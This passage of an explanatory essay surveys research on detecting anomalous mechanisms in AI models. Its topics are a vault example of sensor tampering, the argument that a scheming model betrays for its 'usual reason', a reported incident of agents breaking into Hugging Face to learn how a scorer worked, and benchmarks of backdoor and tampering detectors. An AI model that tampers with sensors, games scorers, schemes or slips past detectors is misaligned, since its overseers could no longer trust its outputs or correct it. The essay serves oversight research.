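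2. Of these, keep only those that also account for the camera's reading on the new input, and for the plate's reading on the new input, each taken separately.
3. Among the ones that remain, find the one that accounts for the least of the joint reading on the new input. If it leaves the joint reading unexplained, flag the input.

Xu illustrates this with an example in which a robber is coming to a vault, which never happened in the trusted cases. There are five levers, and each costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the first sensor read positive whatever is in the vault, and the fifth does the same for the second sensor. Tampering with both sensors costs two dollars and building the wall costs three, so a search for the cheapest plan with good readings will select tampering.

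| | Build the wall | Tamper with both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Cost | $3 | $2 |
| Why the camera reads positive | The wall keeps the diamond safe, and the camera sees it | Lever 4 |
| Why the plate reads positive | The wall keeps the diamond safe, and the plate feels it | Lever 5 |
| Can a permitted sub-explanation fail to account for the joint reading? | No, because a safe diamond producing both readings explains nearly all the trusted cases | Yes, because both sensors going wrong together explains almost none of them |
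| Result | Passes | Flagged |

Because the wall is new, the original procedure could have dropped it from the explanation and raised a false alarm. The revised procedure has to keep the wall, because without it the explanation can't account for either reading. Once the explanation includes a safe diamond, it also accounts for the two readings occurring together.

The tampering plan fails only because a sub-explanation can imply that the camera is positive and that the plate is positive without implying that both are. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. It makes sense only if an explanation is a set of separate links and the joint reading needs its own link. In Christiano's version, one link runs from variation in whether the diamond is safe to the covariance of the sensors, and every permitted sub-explanation must include it. Another runs from variation in tampering to the same covariance,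 but a sub-explanation may leave it out because it contributes almost nothing on the trusted set.

Filan asked why the explanation couldn't be that the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, that would explain both readings, so they wouldn't be two separate accidents. Xu replied that a mechanism has to be more detailed, because the AI still had to interfere with one sensor and then the other to get what it wanted. But he also found it plausible that "the AI wanted it" is a valid mechanism, and called this part of the theory confusing. He thought it would be simpler to start with a predictor that only forecasts the effects of other people's actions.

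The repair also works only if the diamond is the last thing the two readings have in common. If the camera and the plate both report through one computer, their joint reading depends on that computer's record in every trusted case. The explanation has to include this link, so a thief who changes the record could go undetected. More sensors with independent routes would make this harder, and Christiano notes that the real world has a much richer set of relationships than his two-sensor example.

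An AI might also change the sensors for good reasons. Filan suggested that it could keep the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert, which would alter how their judgements vary together. Xu's fallback is that people do the upgrading themselves. If they add a sixth camera, the AI ignores it until they have collected a new trusted set, using the first five cameras to check that all is well. People could still ask the AI for things that appeared in the old trusted set, such as a strawberry or some iron. Xu had not worked out how they could ask for a better camera and considered the question mostly outside the scope of the research.

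ARC put the two-sensor repair aside until it had a better account of explanations. Christiano thought the repair was plausible for the simple statistical explanations ARC was studying in 2022, but he was more confident that ARC had chosen the right problem than that this repair would solve it. Xu thought the main risk was that the distinction between "for the normal reason" and "for any reason" might make no sense.

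### Looking for half-finished tampering

ARC researchers have also discussed a fix that relies on what happens when an AI carries out only part of its plan. If the AI carries out only half the steps of an honest plan to protect the diamond, it might fail to lock the door and let the thief escape with the diamond. This outcome is worse, but the cameras agree because they all show an empty vault. If it carries out only half the steps of a plan to fake the footage, the cameras disagree, with one showing the diamond and another showing an empty stand.

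People could therefore run the predictor on many versions of a plan with some steps removed, and reject the plan if the predicted sensor readings contradict each other for any version. This test doesn't compare the plan with earlier ones, so a defence that uses nanobots could pass as easily as one that uses a locked door. The test would be simple to run if plans were written in plain English, because anyone could make a partial version by deleting sentences. But in the vault story, the AI writes its plans in a code that people can't read, and it isn't obvious what counts as a step.

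The researcher who came up with the nanobots thought this was a clever idea but had several objections. He was least worried about the computing time. A plan with *n* steps has 2<sup>*n*</sup> partial versions, about a quadrillion for 50 steps, but he expected an efficient search to avoid checking them all. In a simple case where each camera needs its own hack, deleting one step at a time is enough to expose the plan, so a 50-step plan needs only 50 extra forecasts. A plan with back-up hacks would need larger deletions.

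Delegation is harder to deal with. Suppose the AI hires a crew to fake the footage, or builds another AI to do it. Its plan is now to find the crew, pay them and let them in. If it skips a step, the crew probably won't do the job, and every camera will show the theft. Partial versions of this plan make the footage look all good or all bad, just as partial versions of an honest plan do.

One possible answer is to delete parts of the *explanation* of why the plan works. The explanation should include separate claims that the crew will fix the first camera and that it will fix the second, and removing either would produce the contradiction. This makes the test similar to the two-sensor repair, and it shares Filan's difficulty: the explanation might contain only the claim that the crew is competent and wants the cameras to look right. It's also unclear what a deletion would do to other parts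 of an explanation. For example, an honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and the former ARC researcher had no idea whether removing that claim would make the forecast contradictory. He said he had never managed to understand how this version was meant to work.

His other objection is that the test can raise false alarms. Suppose the thief plans to fake the footage as well as take the diamond, and a well-behaved AI defends both the vault and the cameras. If half of the AI's steps are missing, the thief reaches only some of the cameras. The sensors then contradict each other, and the test rejects an honest plan. This weakness is serious because a capable thief has good reason to target the cameras too. ARC acknowledged it but had no solution when he described it in 2025.

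### A schemer that acts for its usual reason

All these repairs make a detector more tolerant of new behaviour, but a tolerant detector may also accept a betrayal. Filan noticed this when he and Xu were discussing the AI commander. If "the same reasoning" is broad enough to include learning chess, it may be broad enough to include a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over, both while it waits and when it acts. The former ARC researcher had the same doubt about schemers, a common name for deceptively aligned models. The argument goes as follows:

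1. In every situation, a schemer takes whichever action it expects to bring it the most power in the long run.
2. During training, that action is to behave well, because its developers would otherwise alter it.
3. The trusted set consists of cases like these, so the usual reason for the model's good behaviour is that it helps the model gain power.
4. Later, in some situation, betrayal is the action that brings the most power, and the model takes it.
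5. It therefore betrays people for its usual reason, and a detector that flags only unusual reasons misses the betrayal.

Christiano's point about the paperclip maximiser also answers this argument. The detector has to explain why the model's output *differs* between inputs, and the wish for power is the same on every input. Only the decision to be honest changes when the model betrays people. The conclusion in step 5 doesn't follow, because the motive shared by both situations isn't part of the explanation for the variation.

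He applies the same reasoning to a stranger case, a model that predicts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. At key moments it might conclude that the simulators are about to introduce an error, and predict that error. The model isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the effect is the same as if it were, and a detector could pick up the same change.

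This reply works well if the schemer is perfectly patient. It requires only that the model's decision to behave well never varied in training, even if its reasons were unacceptable. But the former ARC researcher pointed out that a schemer might already commit small, invisible acts of subversion during training. Suppose it does so in 2% of the trusted cases, and ε is 0.001. If those acts affect the behaviour that the detector has to explain, an explanation that holds the decision fixed loses far more than ε allows. Every plausibly good explanation then has to include the mechanism "subvert when it is safe to", which also covers the later betrayal.

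Even with a patient schemer, the method may flag useful new behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. Xu's standard example of useful novelty is a meteor that will kill everyone unless the AI does something drastic to deflect it. Another AI might use the meteor as a distraction and start a rebellion. Both responses would be new, so both could raise a flag, and people would have to work out which AI they were dealing with while the meteor was approaching.

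A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects to score highest, so it has less reason to be patient and is a harder test of Christiano's reply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, apparently more to learn how a test's automated scorer worked than to steal answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex cheating had already become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible, and training had reinforced it.

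If developers had drawn a trusted set from that run, it would have included both honest work and cheating. Unless cheating made up less than ε of the behaviour, no plausibly good explanation could have held the choice between them fixed, and "this might raise the score" could have explained the break-in too. Developers could remove the cheating from the trusted set first, but only if they recognised it, and much of the reason for wanting a detector is to catch cheating they can't recognise. A detector that defined mechanisms more narrowly might still have flagged the break-in, since breaking into another company is very different from most cheating in training. We can't know which would have happened without an actual detector to run.

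### Letting a slower model define the anomaly

Many of these disputes arise because the trusted cases are the only guide to which cases are anomalies. ARC often works on a simpler problem, safe distillation, in which a trusted model, *T*, defines them. *T* gives good answers, but only after thinking for a very long time. Developers train a smarter model, *U*, to solve the same tasks much faster, and they worry that *U* may be a schemer. For simplicity, suppose that both models answer yes-or-no questions. An anomaly is any case in which *U*'s answer differs from the one *T* would give. The detector has to find these cases in about the time it takes to run *U*, because if developers could run *T* every time, they wouldn't need *U*.

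This definition resolves the ambiguity in the earlier examples. If *T* would also approve the nanobot defence, *U*'s approval is normal, however new the defence is. If *U* approves a theft that *T* would reject, that is an anomaly, regardless of *U*'s motive or how long *U* has had it. ARC regards safe distillation as strictly easier than the general problem and thinks a full solution would have to be capable of it.

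Predicting *T*'s answer from the internals of *U* could be possible in principle. *U* learned to solve the tasks that *T* solves, so the information needed may well be somewhere inside *U*, even when *U* gives a different answer. The rough plan was to match parts of *U* with parts of *T* that play the same role, and use the matched parts to predict *T*'s answer.

The former ARC researcher thinks chess shows why this is hopeless in the worst case. Let *U* be a strong chess network, and let *T* be the minimax algorithm, which follows every continuation to the end of the game and then works backwards, assuming that each player chooses the best move. Minimax is completely trustworthy but far too slow to use. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are roughly 600 trillion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each side. The network and the algorithm often choose the same moves, but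 the network may choose them by recognising patterns that have no counterpart in the tree of continuations. Matching their parts therefore can't explain why they agree or reveal when the network plays a bad move on purpose.

He sees little more hope for realistic pairs of models. *T* might write out a long chain of reasoning while *U* answers in a single pass through its network, and it's unclear which parts of one would correspond to which parts of the other. If the models can also search the web or consult people, their agreement depends partly on what they find and what people tell them, which can't be explained by comparing the two networks.

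The objection is stronger against the matching plan than against detection in general. A chess network that loses on purpose presumably computes that a better move was available, and in training it always played the best move it could find. A detector might flag this change in behaviour without using minimax, but that would be Christiano's original method, with its trusted set and fixed decision. Researchers could use the slow model to check whether a flag was correct, but they would need another way to produce the flags.

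## What experiments with anomaly detectors have found

The detectors that researchers have built so far are much simpler than anything ARC has proposed, and they contain no explanation of the model. A typical one scores each new input by how far the model's activations lie from those on trusted inputs. Experiments with such detectors test the goal of mechanistic anomaly detection, but not ARC's method for reaching it. A detector built on explanations might still catch an anomaly that a distance score misses, though ARC's harder method would look unnecessary if distance scores turned out to catch everything.

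### Scoring a set of activations

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points while allowing for the shape of the cloud. Let *x* be the list of activations for a new input, *μ* the average list on trusted inputs, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The distance is

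√[(*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*)].

Suppose a model had only two activations. On trusted inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Two new inputs give the values (2, 2) and (2, −2). Each value on its own is only mildly unusual, and both points are 2.8 units from the centre in ordinary distance. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second, because the two activations are almost never this far apart on trusted inputs. A detector can therefore flag the second input without any information about what either activation represents.

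A detector that measures distance needs a threshold to determine which cases to flag. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks cases the wrong way round. An AUROC of 0.94 means that 94% of such pairs are ranked correctly, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

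### Alice and Bob

The test that shaped most of this work comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023). Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned existing language models to answer binary questions in two ways. The model answers as accurately as it can when the prompt contains "Alice", and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the correct sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36. Under his other rules, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Such rules are often right by luck, so Bob's answers are not simply Alice's answers reversed.

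Mallen and Belrose wrote 12 datasets of this kind and trained eight models on each, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. The detector's trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of the dataset, and the detector had to separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This mimics the situation in which people can check a model's work only on easy problems. The test questions are also harder than the trusted ones, which is a harmless change that a good detector has to ignore while still flagging Bob's answers.

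At each layer of the network (a stage in its calculation), their detector used a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, trained on Alice's easy questions to predict the right answer. The detector then computed the Mahalanobis distance between the list of probe outputs for a new question and the usual list for the trusted questions. Its training included no examples of Bob. With the best type of probe, the average AUROC was 0.94.

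The detector separates everything the model answers as Bob from everything it answers as Alice, including the questions on which Bob's rule happens to give the right answer. Mallen and Belrose's description of this as flagging untruthful behaviour is therefore not strictly accurate, but the separation suits mechanistic anomaly detection, which is about how the model got its answer.

However, the AUROC was practically 1 on the five arithmetic tasks and averaged 0.88 on the other six, with a low of 0.78 on SciQ, a set of science questions. The average excludes a twelfth dataset because all its easy questions had the same answer. Mallen and Belrose found no significant variation between models, which made the result look more general than it was.

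### More names and a newer model

EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen and Belrose did this work, later pointed out a flaw in the test. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score just by recognizing the name. It would then be detecting an unusual input rather than an unusual mechanism, and real triggers are likely to be subtler than a name.

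The team therefore made up 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could no longer identify Bob-like names by novelty alone. The original two-step detector did significantly worse on this version. The best replacement that used only trusted data was the plain Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, which averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B.

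The detector averaged 0.87 across tasks, but it was close to perfect on most of them and poor on SciQ, on judging the sentiment of reviews, and on natural language inference, where the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

The experiments tested online and offline detectors. An online detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new case as it arrives. This is the setting that matters for a model that acts against its developers only once. An offline detector also gets the whole batch of unlabeled test cases in advance. The best offline score averaged 0.94. Bob has a single odd strategy per task, so his cases tend to form a cluster that an offline detector can find. This advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a different kind.

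EleutherAI also tried more mechanistic detectors. These use attribution patching, which estimates how much the final answer would change if one part of the network were altered, for example by replacing its output with its average. The detectors flag answers that depend on an unusual combination of parts. They did better than detectors using raw activations on natural language inference. But according to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of these methods consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations.

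*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives the fullest account and adds results for Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model that the team had kept aside to check its methods. Besides activations and attributions, the detectors used the outputs of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once) and of a normalising flow, which reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution. One detector measured how easily a rephrased question changed the model's answer. Another used a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. For scoring, the main alternative to the Mahalanobis distance was the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

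The best online detector averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The rephrasing detector, tried only on Mistral, scored 0.51, no better than guessing, and the misconception probe scored 0.64. The results by task are more informative than these averages. For each task, the table gives the average AUROC of all the online detectors and the AUROC of the one that did best on that task.

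| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
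| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On non-arithmetic tasks, the detectors on Llama averaged 0.50, which is no better than chance. The "best" columns also overstate performance, because nobody could choose the best detector for a task without labels for the anomalies.

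Some of this failure wasn't caused by the detectors. Llama did not properly learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the science, inference and hemisphere tasks, so there may have been no second mechanism to find. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy questions also had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even Alice's test cases looked very different from the trusted set.

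The failures on population and sentiment are harder to explain away. Llama did learn Bob's rule on both, but no detector reliably separated its two ways of answering. The population answers flipped between easy and hard questions much as the science answers did, but Mistral's detectors reached 0.99 despite the same flip. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop odd behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then gave the work lower priority.

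### Why the early figure did not carry over

The original 0.94 was partly due to the fixed names, the mix of tasks and the choice of models. When Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions of the test on Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. Five of the eleven tasks were arithmetic, which has stayed easy since. Eight models had given similar results, but the first new model that provided a real check gave quite different ones.

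Adding more kinds of detector did little to help, because most of them measured the same thing. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those of a simple count of autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data. Attribution detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but they performed worse overall, and combining them with activations did not improve results.

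The gap between Alice's average activations and Bob's did predict success. Johnston and colleagues squared this gap and divided it by the total variation in the activations. No detector did well where the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. A distance score therefore finds a second mechanism when it moves the activations far, but a model can switch rules without moving them far, as Llama did on the population task.

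Johnston and colleagues raise the possibility that models with more training are harder to monitor in this way. If so, the methods would become less effective as the need for them grew. But the evidence comes from only two models, and Llama's odd behaviour was also weaker than Mistral's, so I think it is weak evidence of a trend.

### Faked measurements

An older benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the vault example. It consists of four datasets about sensor tampering. In each, a model learns to predict several measurements of some outcome. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In the larger untrusted set, they are sometimes all positive although the outcome is bad, and these cases are not labeled. The detector has to separate these fake positives from the real ones.

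In one dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program. The list starts with a diamond in it, some lines of code act as robber and protector, and three measurements give the greatest shine, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one fake positive, the robber's code removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector's code has rewritten the functions behind the other two measurements. The second dataset consists of stories, written by GPT-4, in which an AI has to meet a profit target and may fool the auditors instead. The third is an artificial puzzle about edits to a text. The fourth contains programs that pass all their tests, though some of the programs are wrong.

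Roger and colleagues compared each technique with simple baselines and with a ceiling, the same kind of model trained on the true labels. One technique, "dirtiness probing", is close to anomaly detection. It trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, which should work if fake positives look less like the trusted ones than real positives do. Another technique looks for evidence of tampering in cases where the measurements contradict each other. Like ARC's idea about half-finished plans, it relies on botched attempts.

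On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the baselines, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but fell far short of a nearly perfect ceiling. A simple probe trained on the trusted set scored below 0.5 there, so it tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. Probing for tampering also did best on the text puzzle. On the programs with tests, no technique came much closer to the ceiling than the baselines did. The base model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, so it may not have been able to distinguish wrong programs from correct ones.

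These results date from 2023 and from models with at most seven billion weights. The experimental design remains more useful than the numbers. Unlike the Alice and Bob tasks, it includes several sensors, and an attempt to tamper with them can partly fail. But Roger and colleagues concede that in two of the four datasets, failed tampering never leaves strong evidence, which makes those datasets considerably less realistic.

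### Detectors from 2026

A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), uses changes to the model's weights instead of its activations. It randomly nudges the trained weights many times, keeping them close to their original values. After each nudge, it measures how well the model still reproduces its original output on the new input, and how well it still does on each trusted input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a nudge that damages one should damage the other, so their measurements should rise and fall together. The method flags an input whose measurements don't follow those of the trusted set. This tests whether two outputs share a mechanism more directly than measuring the distance between their activations, though it still doesn't produce an explanation in ARC's sense.

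Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned the backdoor well, the Mahalanobis distance already had an AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma 2B and 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B. The new method reached 1.00 and 0.99. The difference was much greater when the trigger depended on meaning, with Gemma giving a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. On this test, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, barely better than guessing, the best of the other activation detectors scored 0.76, and the new method scored 0.98.

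The paper also reports a test on a quirky model, in which the method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this test used the addition task with the two original names, did not move from easy to hard questions, and used a version of the method that has access to the whole test batch. Simple detectors do very well under similar conditions. A test on the sentiment or population task, using Llama and varied names, would be more informative, but the paper does not include one.

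Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested how clean a trusted set has to be by adding triggered images to an image classifier's trusted set until 5% of it was triggered. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for one version of the method and from 1.00 to 0.88 for another. An average over trusted cases degrades gradually like this, whereas Christiano's procedure would let the backdoor pass once its share of the trusted set exceeded ε.

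The method's main drawback is that it is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B and 26 on Llama 8B, while an activation detector takes roughly a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and theirs to confirm. That would save time, but the combination could catch only anomalies that the fast detector had flagged. They also warn that detectors which read activations can become less effective when someone optimises against them.

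*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with larger models, of up to 32 billion weights. The researchers trained guard models, which read a conversation and classify it as safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow set of examples. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, such as scheming, extreme flattery and lying about the use of software tools. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would raise a flag.

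At that threshold, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the bad conversations on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. Detection rose from 46% to 65% for jailbreaks and from 37% to 48% for scheming, but the combination caught only 1.8% of the cases of insecure code and 2.7% of those in which the assistant misled a user about a missing or failed tool. Detection improved with model size, but the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion weights matched or beat a guard model 20 times as large used alone.

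The same detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the trusted data, the figure dropped to 7.6%, and the detector caught as many bad conversations as before. Xu proposed this kind of remedy when he suggested adding harmless novelties to an approved list, and here it needed few examples. But people have to recognise that the novelty is harmless. The detector also measures distance using the guard model's activations, not those of the model that wrote the reply, so it detects unfamiliar conversations. It could miss an assistant that produced a familiar-looking reply through an unusual internal process.

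*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports stronger results on a narrower task. Its detector ranks groups of prompts by an activation score to find the group that triggers a hidden behaviour. On all eight backdoored models, the true trigger group stood out from the harmless groups by 7 to 205 standard deviations. The detector also scored the triggers above prompts that closely resembled them. But it can only find a trigger that is among the candidates it ranks.

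### How far the test beds resemble the real problem

In all the quirky-model tests, as in the real problem, the detector gets trusted cases but no labelled anomalies. In EleutherAI's versions, the trusted cases are easier than the ones the detector must judge. The experimenters can score the detector because they put the odd behaviour in the model themselves, but that is also the main reason to doubt that the scores would transfer to odd behaviour that nobody put there deliberately.

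Training a model to follow one rule for some names and another rule for others rewards it for keeping the two rules separate. A habit that emerged on its own might leave a fainter trace in the activations, or one mixed up with ordinary behaviour, so I give the failures more weight than the successes. If a detector misses a simple, deliberately installed rule, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Even the failures aren't conclusive, since a model that starts acting against its developers might change far more internally than one that starts counting positive words.

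The design also guarantees that the trusted answers come from an honest mechanism. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that a model might instead answer every question with a single mechanism that never tracks the truth but gives false answers only to questions people can't check. The human simulator in the vault story is such a model. A detector would have no honest mechanism like Alice's to compare with one like Bob's, so a high score on the quirky tasks doesn't show whether it would catch this kind of model.

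Adversarial examples are inputs subtly altered to fool a classifier. They avoid part of this difficulty because nobody trains the classifier to fall for them. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests that they might be a better stand-in for a scheming model than backdoors are. The results so far are mixed. EleutherAI's activation detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues got between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack, on an ordinary classifier, using a detector that had access to the whole test batch.

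Jenner and his co-authors worry that every benchmark with known answers may be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to tell whether it is. They suggest looking for methods that do well on many different benchmarks. The activation detectors fail that standard, since none of them did well even across ten tasks of the same type on two models of similar size. Functional attribution has not yet been tested on the tasks where they failed. None of these experiments use the naturally occurring behaviours that Christiano proposed in 2022, such as a character screaming from fear or from excitement.

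## What a heuristic explanation is

Christiano's procedure for flagging outputs needs an explanation that an algorithm can take apart and compute with, which none of these detectors contains. ARC wants this explanation to be less strict than a mathematical proof but stricter than a plausible story about what the neurons are doing.

### Why a proof asks too much

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower limits on a neural network's accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a project that ARC supported. The network was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. The proof that takes the most work runs the network on every possible input, which gives the best possible limit. At the other extreme, a one-line proof shows only that the accuracy is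 at least 0%. The proofs in between use some understanding of how the network works, and a better understanding allows a shorter proof of the same limit.

The difficulty came from interactions inside the network that have nothing to do with how it solves the task. Each leaves a small error term, and a proof has to use the worst-case value of every one. These errors compound, so the shorter proofs gave looser limits. This happened in a model with a single layer. Gross and his co-authors suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

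ARC concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks because proving that things are unrelated is so hard. For example, researchers who study image networks have found a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, they would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume that none does unless someone finds one.

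A heuristic explanation makes this habit formal. It gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. ARC produced one for the same tiny transformer, approximating the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits were. Unlike a proved lower limit, though, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

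### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default rule for estimating how often two events both happen. If we have an estimate of each event's probability and know nothing about how the events are related, we should multiply the two probabilities. This is the presumption of independence, and any argument that reveals a connection between the events can overturn it.

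Suppose *x* and *y* are random bits, each true half the time. How often are "*x*" and "*x* or *y*" both true? The first is true with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4, so the presumption gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Then somebody points out that *x* appears in both statements. If *A* and *B* equal 1 when the statements are true and 0 when they are false, the exact rule is

E[*AB*] = E[*A*] E[*B*] + Cov(*A*, *B*),

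and the presumption amounts to setting the covariance to zero. Here it isn't zero. We can write "*x* or *y*" as *x* + *y* − *xy*. The covariance of *x* with itself is 1/4, with *y* it is 0, and with *xy* it is 1/8, so the total is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Adding this to 3/8 gives 1/2, which is correct, because "*x* or *y*" is true whenever *x* is.

Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about prime numbers. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability roughly 1/ln *N*, so the presumption gives a probability of 1/(ln *N*)<sup>2</sup> that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime. This predicts about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and infinitely many overall. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, which is impossible because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, and therefore more likely to be prime.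 All the known corrections together raise the estimate for *x* and *x* + 2 by about 30%.

The argument about consecutive primes gave its false conclusion a probability of 1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu explain that such a probability covers uncertainty from chance but not the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. Likewise, an estimate that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe would depend on the connections found so far, and a single overlooked one could change it completely.

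### From arguments to estimates

A heuristic estimator, *G*, is an algorithm that takes a formal expression *X* for some quantity and an argument *π*, and returns *G*(*X* | *π*), a best estimate of *X* given *π*. In the example with the bits, *G* should return 3/8 if *π* contains only the two separate probabilities, and 1/2 if *π* also includes the fact that *x* is shared.

A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a formal proof establishes a statement. A verifier needs only one valid proof to accept a statement, and without one it reaches no conclusion. An estimator always returns a number, and it may have to combine several conflicting arguments. Neither program generates arguments, so an estimate can only be as good as the arguments supplied.

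*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of adding twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. A heuristic estimator with no information about any particular digit should count each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and estimate the total as 90. If an argument shows that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 90.5. After twenty such arguments, one for each digit, it reaches 78, the exact sum.

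Learning that the first digit is 5 changes only the estimate for that digit. A pollster would instead treat the digits already seen as evidence about the rest. ARC wants estimators that avoid this kind of extrapolation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu concede that a thousand random tests in which a circuit always outputs 1 are more convincing evidence that it nearly always does so than a heuristic argument would be. But the tests do not show *why* it does so, and ARC needs the reasons to tell mechanisms apart. The 2022 definition of an estimator does not rule out sampling. ARC calls the estimators it wants "deductive" and admits that it cannot define the term formally.

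### Carrying cumulants through a network

A network combines many quantities, so a heuristic explanation has to use presumptions about each pair to estimate the final output. The simplest method, mean propagation, tracks only the average of each intermediate result. If *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation wrongly estimates the average of *z*<sup>2</sup> as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true average is 1. Tracking covariances as well as means fixes this, because the covariance of *z* with itself is 1.

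Covariances can still miss a connection that involves three quantities at once. Let *x* and *y* each be +1 or −1 at random, and let *z* = *xy*. All three average zero and every pair has a covariance of zero, yet the product *xyz* is always 1. What the means and covariances leave out here is the third cumulant, which for any three quantities is

κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = E[*XYZ*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]E[*Z*] − Cov(*X*, *Y*)E[*Z*] − Cov(*X*, *Z*)E[*Y*] − Cov(*Y*, *Z*)E[*X*].

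The first cumulant is the mean, and the second is the variance or covariance. Each later cumulant measures the part of a relationship among several quantities that smaller groups of them do not account for. A joint cumulant of independent quantities is zero, so setting an unknown cumulant to zero extends the presumption of independence to groups of any size.

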